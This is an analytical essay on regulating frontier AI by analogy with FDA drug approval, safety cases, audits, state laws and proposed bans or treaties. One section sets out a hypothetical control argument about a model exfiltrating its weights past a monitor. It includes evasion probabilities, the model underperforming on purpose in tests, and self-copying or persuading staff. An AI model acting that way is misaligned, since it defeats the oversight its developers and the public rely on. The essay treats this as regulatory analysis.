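An approval system also does harm when it keeps good drugs away from patients. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs had fallen from an average of about 40 a year before the 1962 amendments to about 16 a year after them, and he attributed nearly all of the fall to the new law. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an advocacy text, builds on his study to argue that the FDA does more harm than good.

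Peltzman's critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and fell in other countries too. In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, whose rules were looser. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the stricter rules, those rules roughly halved it, which is a large effect but much smaller than the whole decline. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, judging by how many of the earlier ones failed the Academy's review.

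How strict the standard of proof should be depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose half of the drugs that reach a trial work. Let *z* be the number of standard errors by which patients on the drug do better than the control group. For a useless drug *z* averages 0, and for a good one in a trial of ordinary size it averages about 2.8. If approving a useless drug does *R* times as much harm as refusing a good one, the regulator does least harm by approving when

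z > 1.4 + ln(R) / 2.8

| Harm of a wrong approval relative to a wrong refusal (*R*) | Pass mark (*z*) | Chance of approving a useless drug | Chance of approving a good drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 28% | 99% |
| 1 | 1.40 | 8% | 92% |
| 4.8 | 1.96 | 2.5% | 80% |
| 10 | 2.22 | 1.3% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 3.87 | 1 in 18,000 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.33 | 1 in 8 billion | 0.02% |

FDA's usual threshold, a 2.5 percent chance of approving a useless drug, makes sense in this model if a wrong approval is about five times as bad as a wrong refusal. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat made a much fuller calculation in 2019, using data on how much harm each disease does. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, they found a best threshold of between 24 and 28 percent, which made FDA's far too strict. FDA's threshold was slightly too lenient for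 prostate cancer, where the best was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent.

### An FDA for AI

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, said that AI models might have to be proved safe before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Hayes, Jolson and colleagues explain in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the June executive order rejected mandatory approval and gave the government up to 30 days for each voluntary review. Just Security notes that the order still set up a government benchmark for dangerous cyber abilities, which a mandatory system would need. The MONITOR Act would now make approval mandatory.

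Thirty days is about right for checking records and running automated tests, but too short for an experiment with people, such as the eight-week trial of novices in a biology laboratory. The FDA normally gets 180 days to review a drug that has already been through years of trials.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of FDA, and Carson Ezell doubted that simply copying drug approval would work for frontier AI, because a frontier model is hard to define as a product, nobody knows the range of harms it could do, the harms can spread from one user to others, and many companies may share in building and adapting one system. *Certified Safe*, from the same year, supported approval but recommended several preparations before regulators applied it to frontier models. It noted that FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use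 AI. Unlike frontier models, those devices have a stated purpose and a defined group of patients.

Several parts of drug approval would still transfer well. The regulator could require a developer to file its test plan before running the tests, so that the developer could not pick the best result afterwards, as Biogen could with its failed trials. An experiment on weapons assistance could compare people who have the model with people who do not. The regulator could approve a particular set of weights with a particular set of safeguards, and require new evidence when either changed. It could allow a few hundred customers at first and more later. It could also refuse a model for lack of evidence, without having to show that the model was dangerous.

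Surrogates are a much bigger problem for AI than for drugs. The outcome that matters is a catastrophe, so every test of a frontier model measures a substitute, such as an exam score or the result of a simulated attack. Researchers showed that the heart drugs were harmful by counting deaths in a controlled trial, but nobody can run the equivalent experiment for a catastrophe. An AI licence would therefore resemble an accelerated approval with no confirmatory trial. For lesser harms, such as fraud or ordinary hacking, regulators could collect real data after release, but they would face the same difficulty that hid the effects of Vioxx. These crimes are already common, so regulators would need a comparison group to see whether a model had increased them.

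The balance between wrong approvals and wrong refusals also differs from that for drugs. If wrongly approving a frontier model is a thousand times as bad as wrongly refusing one, a regulator with a test as weak as an ordinary drug trial should approve only about one safe model in seven. If it is a million times as bad, the regulator should approve about one in 5,000, which is effectively a ban. A trial about 13 times as large would distinguish safe models from unsafe ones well enough for the regulator to approve almost all the safe ones, even at the million-to-one ratio. But more data helps only if the test measures the right thing. A trial of flecainide with 13 times as many patients would have given stronger evidence that the drug suppresses extra heartbeats, without testing whether it prevents deaths.

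### When the danger comes before the sale

A drug company can store a dangerous compound for years without hurting anyone. The first serious risk comes when the company gives the drug to people, and the FDA's control starts just before then. A frontier model can do serious harm while only its developer is using it, so a licence for public release would come too late to prevent it.

The closest equivalent of the FDA's 30-day check before phase 1 would be permission to train a model above a certain size, followed by permission to use it internally. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider separate gates for training, for releasing the weights and for giving customers access. Before training there is no model to test, so the regulator would have to judge the developer's plans, its security and its results with smaller models. Those results might mislead the regulator, as animal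 tests did with TGN1412.

The next gate could work better, because the regulator could require the developer to widen access in stages as evidence accumulates. At first, only a few staff would use the model, and it would have no internet connection or access to the systems that train its successor. Drug trials similarly increase doses and the number of participants gradually. Staged access limits harm only if the containment holds, however, and unlike a drug, a sufficiently capable model might copy itself and persuade staff to widen its use.

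### Constitutional limits

Unlike drugs, AI involves speech, because models produce text and people write the programs that train them. The First Amendment therefore limits an American licensing law in ways it never limited FDA's control over drug sales. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, which nobody can read. They expect courts to protect what users write with a model's help as the users' own speech.

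A rule that requires permission before speaking is a prior restraint, which American courts usually reject. But Mark and Scher think approval of models would survive even if the First Amendment applies, because it would be an administrative procedure with safeguards for the applicant. They are much less hopeful about a law that let the government classify AI research, because the government would have to show that publishing the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They also argue that Congress would have to pass a new law, since agencies cannot claim such a large power under existing ones, and that normal rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

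Older cases about speech suggest that the constitutionality of requiring approval before sale would depend on how Congress writes the law. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, to go to court themselves and to carry the burden of proof there. If judges applied that rule to AI models, the regulator would carry the burden of proof, which drug approval places on the manufacturer to protect the public. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Court required permits for speech to follow "narrow, objective, and definite standards". A standard as broad as the FDA's judgment about benefits and risks might not meet that requirement.

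Precise standards would also guard against politically motivated refusals, which the Cato Institute (2026) considers an especially high risk for a product that people use to express themselves. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that mandatory vetting would add little security and would harm innovation and competition. Published tests and pass marks would make a licensing law easier to defend in court. Congress could set them most easily for cyberattack and for security against theft. No accepted test exists for harmful aims, so a refusal on that ground would rest mostly on officials' judgment, and a court that treated models as speech would be most likely to strike it down.

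## Letting developers write the safety plan and regulators judge it

A regulator that has no accepted test for whether a model has harmful aims can still require the developer to explain why the model is safe. Under management-based regulation, the developer writes its own safety plan, and an outsider checks that the developer follows it or, in stricter versions, that the plan is good enough.

### From a plan to a safety case

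In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American plants had more than a dozen accidents in the 1980s that could have ended as badly, and in 1990 Congress responded with a planning rule. As Coglianese and Nash explain in *Management-Based Strategies* (2006), a plant has to list its hazardous chemicals, work out how they could cause a catastrophe, and write and carry out a plan to prevent one. The rule doesn't require any particular safety device or set a maximum accident rate.

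A safety case adds an argument that the plan is enough. Britain adopted safety cases for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 workers. According to *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020), each operator has to describe how it will prevent blowouts, what risks its pipelines pose and what workers should do in an emergency, and the Health and Safety Executive has to approve the case. Norwegian operators write similar plans with the regulator and the unions but do not need approval. The United States began requiring plans and independent audits after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. Nobody had yet established which of these systems works best.

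For a frontier model, the process would have four steps:

1. The developer identifies the ways in which the model could cause a catastrophe.
2. It sets thresholds in pairs: a test result that counts as dangerous, and the strength its safeguards must have once a model gets that result.
3. It argues that the model with those safeguards poses no more risk than the company has said it will accept.
4. An outsider accepts the argument, rejects it or asks for more evidence.

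*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three arguments a developer can make in the third step: that the model cannot do the dangerous thing (inability), that the safeguards would prevent harm even if it could (control), and that the model is unlikely to try (alignment).

The easiest safety argument to test is that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm, but developers are becoming less able to make it. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its models pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk is low.

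### A short example

Suppose a developer wants to use a new model as a coding agent on its own servers. The hazard is that the model copies its weights to an outside computer, and the company has said it will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that this happens. It makes a control argument:

- To get the weights out, the model must gain access to the files, pack them into a form it can send, and get them through the network's limits.
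- The developer told the model to try each step in a test. A monitoring system caught 90 percent of the attempts at each one.
- Getting one step past the monitor does not make the next step easier to hide.
- The developer will shut the model down the first time the monitor catches it.
- In a real attempt, the model would be no better at evading the monitor than it was in the tests.
- The chance of success is therefore at most 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

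An examiner can check most of this. Engineers can search the network for a shortcut that skips a step, and test the steps together to see whether one trick works on all of them. If it does, the model's chance of success is 1 in 10. The promise to shut the model down matters too, because a model that could try 1,000 times would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding.

The argument depends most on the premise about real attempts. A model trying to escape would have a reason to do badly when its developer asked it to practise. If the monitor caught only half of its real attempts at each step, the chance of success would be 1 in 8, or 125 times the accepted risk.

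The developer could support this premise by hiring skilled engineers to play the model. If they can't get past the monitor after weeks of trying, a model that is no more skilled probably can't either. That evidence gets weaker as models improve, and it counts for little once a model is clearly better than the engineers.

Even so, a safety case helps a regulator by narrowing a vague disagreement about whether the model is safe to a disagreement about a single premise. The regulator can reject the case over that premise without having to write a standard for every model.

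### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

The best evidence on planning rules comes from American factories. In the 1980s, many residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukemia cases. By the end of the decade, campaigners seemed likely to win a state law banning or phasing out many chemicals. Coglianese and Nash recount that industry negotiated a planning law to head off the bans. Since 1989, companies in Massachusetts have had to track the toxic chemicals they use and write plans to use less. A state-authorized planner certifies each plan, but companies don't have to carry the plans out.

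Fourteen states adopted laws like this. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare plants that the laws covered with plants in other states. She compared changes in their toxic releases, so that states with cleaner factories to begin with would not distort the result. Releases fell more at the covered plants, which were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* puts the difference at 30 percent and reports that it had disappeared once the laws had been in place for six years.

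That is a large effect for a law that let companies ignore their own plans. Writing the plan probably led managers to notice waste that was cheap to cut. The effect may have faded because the plants ran out of cheap improvements, or because plants in other states found the same ones later. Either way, a planning rule seems better at getting companies to make easy improvements than at making them keep improving.

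Reporting rules may also have exaggerated the fall. A plant had to report its releases of a chemical only if it used more than a threshold amount, so a plant whose use dropped just below the threshold would seem to have cut its releases to zero. EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on research that included Bennear's study, estimates that this could explain up to 40 percent of the decline reported in Massachusetts. Plants elsewhere faced similar thresholds, so part of the error should cancel out when Bennear compares states.

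Plans can improve paperwork without improving safety. Coglianese and Nash cite a British study in which facilities with formal environmental management systems kept better records and trained more workers than similar facilities without them, but had just as many accidents and enforcement actions. Most of the research they review is more favorable, though much of it relies on managers' accounts of their own plants.

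The EPA report adds to Coglianese and Lazer's conditions that it expects planning rules to be good value when the size of the risk is uncertain, as it is with frontier AI. But researchers could tell that the chemical laws had stopped making a difference because factories reported their releases in pounds. If planning stopped reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe after a few years, there would be no comparable figure to show it.

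### What the state laws and the EU code require

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, applies most of its duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires such a company to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, decides whether those safeguards are adequate, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model.

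The statute defines the catastrophe in the same terms as the July FRONTIER bill, but it lets the developer choose the test and the pass mark. A company could decide that a model becomes dangerous only when it can make a biological weapon with no human help, and the law has no provision that would rule out this threshold as too high.

New York's law copies most of this. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act also forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. That requirement is legally close to a licence, but the statement must identify the company's addresses, owners and contacts, and the act does not make filing depend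 on whether the model is safe.

Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from January 2028, under Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Neither California nor New York requires one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but that it was dropped during negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

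According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor in Illinois will see unredacted documents and report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the framework rules. The developer still chooses the thresholds, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit therefore doesn't assess whether the safeguards are adequate, only whether the developer complied with the rules.

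The EU's code of practice comes closest to a safety case. Developers who sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, and a report on each model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. The AI Office can object to weak reasoning, and the European Commission can order a model off the market. But developers define what is acceptable, and they do not have to wait for approval before releasing a model.

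| Rule | Who sets the thresholds | Who checks, and against what |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer | State attorney general, against the law and the developer's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | State office and attorney general, against the law and the developer's own framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Auditor hired by the developer, against the framework rules, from 2028 |
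| EU code of practice | Developer, with reasons | EU AI Office, against the code's criteria |

None of these rules sets a level of safety. They do require companies to keep their promises, which is more than Massachusetts required of its factories. But a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to make vaguer promises, and it can also change the ones it has made. California gives a developer 30 days to publish a modified framework and the reasons for the change, so a company could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later.

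### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent.

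The scores measure what companies have written down, not how well a commitment would work or whether the company keeps it. Deciding how far a paragraph meets a criterion also takes judgment, and industries with decades of accidents behind them set a demanding standard for comparison. To allow for that standard, Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. It would get 54 percent, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore does not come from immature science.

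Within that figure, a company that copied its best peers would score 75 percent on governance, such as who makes decisions and who can challenge them, but only 39 percent on analysing risk. Companies can copy a decision-making structure from a bank, but not a method for estimating how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe.

Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also left themselves discretion over important decisions, for example by promising only that they "may consider" a pause. A company can keep that promise just by discussing a pause, so an auditor would have little to report.

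### Anthropic's licence to itself

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known attempt by a developer to bind itself. The first version, from September 2023, worked like a licence that the company issued to itself. It defined AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards for models above a certain capability. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

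Anthropic specified levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above for later, when it expected to know more about stronger models. The detailed levels worked fairly well. To meet level 3, the company built filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons, and it turned on the level 3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies.

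Anthropic replaced the policy on February 24, 2026, before reaching the higher levels, and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It gave three main reasons. First, its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and stronger models had come out by the time it finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards for the higher levels, such as protecting weights from the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

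Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds a commercial reason. An executive told Time that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes safety goals it describes as non-binding, along with a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances.

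Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the change as a broken promise, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. That conclusion goes too far, since the level 3 safeguards exist and cost money. But the commitment to pause was supposed to matter most when stopping was expensive, and Anthropic removed it before ever having to use it.

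The company deserves some credit for saying that it could have defined level 4 to be easy to meet, and that it chose not to because that would have defeated the purpose. A less candid developer would have chosen the easy definition, and outsiders might never have noticed. A regulator who lets companies define the higher levels later should expect some of them to make those levels easy to meet.

A law that bound every developer would have addressed the concern about competitors, at least within its borders, but it would not have made the thresholds clearer or the security more achievable. A regulator that copied the 2023 policy into law would have faced the same gap at level 4, and would have had to fill it, stop the models or relax the requirement. The state laws would not have prevented the revision either. If the policy had been Anthropic's legally required framework, California law would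 have required only that the company publish the change and justify it, and Anthropic did both.

### Who judges the plan

Audits could make promises like these more reliable. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can give:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system.
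- Level 2 gives auditors more confidence because they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Several of its many contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and might gain from more auditing, but the levels are a sensible way to stop a light inspection from passing as a thorough one.

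In the example of the stolen weights, a level 1 auditor might have to accept the developer's figure of 90 percent. A level 2 auditor could look at the test records and interview the staff who ran the tests. But even a level 4 audit would rule out only deception by the company. The argument depends on whether the model deceived the company, and an honest developer could be wrong about that.

Audits also go out of date. Anthropic issued three more versions of its policy between the February revision and the end of May, so an annual auditor would have several sets of promises to check. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change.

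In Illinois the developer will hire and pay the auditor, though the fee can't depend on the result, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains. That rule prevents the crudest form of bribery, but it doesn't stop a developer from hiring a different auditor the next year. If only five companies need this kind of audit, an auditor that upsets one of them risks losing a fifth of its possible market.

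An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much auditors' independence matters. Esther Duflo and three other economists reported in 2013 on 473 industrial plants that had to commission pollution audits. When plants chose and paid their own auditors, they routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

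An AI regulator could easily copy the random assignment and the central fund. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also call for standard contracts, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and a body that audits the auditors. Rechecking would be harder to copy, because a second inspector in Gujarat could put a probe in the same chimney, but two honest experts can read the same AI safety case and disagree about it. The external auditors that developers must hire by December 31 under the White House accord will face this difficulty if they are asked to judge adequacy as well as compliance.

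Developers don't pay government examiners, but an examiner may hope to work for a developer later. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* describes how officials who hope to move to industry can become reluctant to impose strict requirements. The risk is high in AI because developers pay far more than governments and few people have the necessary skills. A long ban on examiners joining companies they have judged would help, but it would make recruitment harder.

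A government examiner's main advantage is the power to refuse approval. Britain's offshore regulator can refuse a safety case, while an auditor in Illinois can only write a critical report. An AI examiner with that power could reject the argument about the weights because nobody had tried hard enough to get past the monitor, and the developer could return with better evidence. If the model were more skilled than any available attacker, the developer might have no better evidence, and the examiner would have to decide whether to approve the model anyway.

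## What a prohibition has to specify, and how past bans fared

If a legislature bans a model, no examiner has to decide how long a filter must hold out against skilled attackers or what evidence of harmless aims is enough, because no safeguard makes the forbidden activity legal. But lawmakers still have to define the activity clearly enough for a company to know when it is breaking the law, and say what would end the ban.

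### The October 2025 statement

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, published the best-known call for a ban, which is one sentence long. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text. The proposal would ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

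A law based on this petition would need legal definitions that the petition itself doesn't, including which scientists count, what question they are asked, and how many may disagree. Suppose a statute required 90 percent of a named panel to put the chance of losing control below 1 in 1,000. Anyone could check whether the panel had reached that figure, but its members would be estimating the same unknown probability that makes a licence hard to write. There is clearly no consensus yet. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

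Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64 percent agreement with the statement and 5 percent support for the status quo. A poll gives a say to the people who would bear the risk, though it can't show whether a technology is safe. The July FRONTIER bill's formula, which weighed benefits against risks, did not give them a say.

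### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI temporarily.

The definition in Sanders and Casar's superintelligence bill changed within three weeks. In their September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By September 23, it covered a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The change matters because frontier models already match people across a fairly broad range of tasks.

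The newer wording still leaves much undefined. A model might beat the average adult at 80 of 100 listed kinds of office work but beat the best specialists at only 20. Whether it is legal would depend on which humans the law uses for comparison and on who wrote the list.

A second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This describes the danger well, but nobody can test for that ability directly. Inspectors would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as hacking or deception, and would need to know what level of each is too high.

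The pause is much clearer. It would start at once, apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A licensing law would then replace it. Stan reports that a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

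That condition for lifting the pause concerns the regulator. The department could meet it by hiring all its staff and writing clear rules, even if those rules were inadequate and no one had learned how to make a powerful model safe. The pause would allow time to work on the rules, which is useful, but it would only postpone the problem of specifying adequate safeguards.

The bill lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include a system's ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that display these characteristics, but Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. If the bill bans every system that can deceive people, it probably bans most chatbots now on sale.

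The penalties make vague wording riskier. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to know what they forbid. A definition based on the number of training operations would probably survive a vagueness challenge, but one based on "most domains or tasks" might not.

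Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gives the bill long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress.

### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition of states led by the United States and China. The full draft text (2025) divides the training of AI models into three tiers:

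- Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model without asking.
- From 10^22 to 10^24, the developer must hand over its code and data for review, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country's inspectors can refuse.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal, apart from exceptions that the coalition's technical body grants for purposes such as safety evaluation or medicine.

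The draft also bans further training of existing models beyond 10^23 operations. It lets people keep using these models, partly because developers have already released the weights of many and no government could recall every copy.

Enforcement depends on counting chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored, declared facility. One H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, and a skilled developer might use half of that capacity. Sixteen would therefore perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, reaching 10^22 operations in a week but needing two years to reach 10^24. A hobbyist or small company could do modest work unsupervised with a cluster this size, but using it to break the ban would take too long to be practical.

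Finally, the treaty restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

Scher and colleagues considered licensing and rejected it. They argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, "including regulators or an international standards body", so a licensing authority would have no sound basis for granting a license. They think even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, given how strictly governments control much smaller risks from nuclear power. They also argue that tests on a finished model come too late, because controlling everyone who can run a dangerous model is much harder than stopping its training. They concede that bans are usually not the best way to deal with dangerous technologies.

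The draft's middle tier is still a licence, and the draft gives inspectors few criteria beyond the list of approved techniques. This matters less than it would at the frontier. Models trained at the middle tier's scale have so far been harmless, so a mistaken approval should do little damage.

The agreement would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting it:

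- alignment researchers with a record, over years, of solving the problems they set out to solve
- a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- a single, globally monitored project to build it carefully

Researchers would be gathering their evidence from weak models, so it would remain unclear whether their results held for stronger ones. The exceptions for safety research would help if the coalition allowed larger models for that purpose. But someone would eventually have to predict how a model would behave before anyone had built it. The treaty lets governments take decades to make that prediction, whereas a licensing office would be under pressure to decide sooner because an applicant would be waiting.

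### How long a compute threshold lasts

Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their draft that a limit on capability would be better than a limit on computation. But nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Computation is "an available proxy" for capability, though it becomes a worse one every year.

Legislators chose a threshold of 10^26 training operations for California's law and the July FRONTIER text to identify the most capable models. But Scher and colleagues point out that algorithms and data keep improving, so a new model below the threshold can match older ones above it. They also found confident public estimates of training computation for only some models, so outsiders often can't tell whether a model exceeds the threshold.

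A licensing law with a compute threshold therefore has the same flaw as a ban with one. A licensing regulator can partly correct it by testing finished models and extending the licence requirement to those that perform well. A ban has to work before training starts, so its threshold needs a margin of safety. Scher and colleagues set their limit slightly below the compute used to train near-frontier models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations.

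There is little agreement on how much training compute should be allowed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Only four give a level above which training would be illegal, and these range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists earlier suggestions for regulatory thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Some of this disagreement may reflect how dangerous each author thought the models of the day were, but a thousandfold range suggests that nobody has a good way to choose the limit.

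Any number chosen would soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. The table shows how long 16 unmonitored H100s would take to train a model as capable as one that needs 10^24 operations today, if the computation needed fell at that rate or twice as fast.

| Years from now | If the need falls threefold a year | If it falls sixfold a year |
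|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 81 days | 20 days |
| 3 | 27 days | 3 days |
| 4 | 9 days | 14 hours |

At the slower rate, to keep the same protection after three years, the coalition would have to monitor any machine more than about 60 percent as powerful as a single H100. Household computers would eventually be powerful enough to need monitoring, which Scher and colleagues think might be impossible and would certainly be wrong, so they want to restrict research as well as computation. Progress may also come in sudden jumps that an average rate doesn't show. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

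The research ban is the weakest part of the proposal. In the United States it would raise the First Amendment problems that Mark and Scher identified, and it would be hard to enforce. About 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, so governments could keep track of many of them. But a few people with ordinary computers might find a better algorithm, and satellite images and electricity bills would not reveal their work.

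### Banning an outcome or banning an act

Some lawyers who advise technology companies object to any ban that names only an outcome, such as "no superintelligence". They say a company will look for a way around the definition. It can argue that its system is not superintelligent, and nobody can prove otherwise until the system has done something terrible. The lawyers want the law to forbid specific acts and abilities that come before that outcome.

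One reply is that any such list will have gaps, because nobody knows which route leads to superintelligence. A physicist in 1939 could see that nuclear fission was dangerous without being able to write rules for centrifuges. Governments also use sanctions and sometimes force against countries that seem to be seeking a nuclear bomb, even if those countries find loopholes in the rules.

The draft treaty combines a broad definition with numerical limits. It forbids superintelligence and anything that materially advances towards it. It then presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an enforcer only has to count operations, not prove intent. A national law could likewise use the broad definition for orders to stop work and reserve prison for breaches of a numerical limit.

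### Carcinogens in food

In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned food additives that cause cancer in people or animals. The clause set no permitted amount, so regulators never had to decide how much cancer risk was acceptable. They still had to determine whether an additive caused cancer, and mostly did so by feeding animals very large doses.

The ban became stricter as chemists' measurements improved from a few parts per million to parts per billion, even though its wording stayed the same. A compute threshold instead becomes looser over time, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of compute.

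Saccharin was the first big test. In 1977 a Canadian study found bladder tumors in rats whose diet was 5 percent saccharin, roughly what a person would get from 800 cans of diet soda a day. FDA had removed the sweetener cyclamate several years earlier, so saccharin was the only artificial sweetener left on the American market. When FDA proposed to ban it, diabetics and dieters protested, and within months Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. Congress kept renewing the suspension, and it dropped the label in 2000 after researchers found that the tumors came from a reaction in rats' urine that doesn't happen in people.

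Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks from the ban, but the courts didn't allow it. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit considered two dyes under a similar clause for colorings. The FDA estimated the lifetime cancer risk from one of them at no more than 1 in 19 billion. The court held that the law allowed no exception, however small the risk. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another appeals court applied the same reasoning to four pesticides that left residues in processed food.

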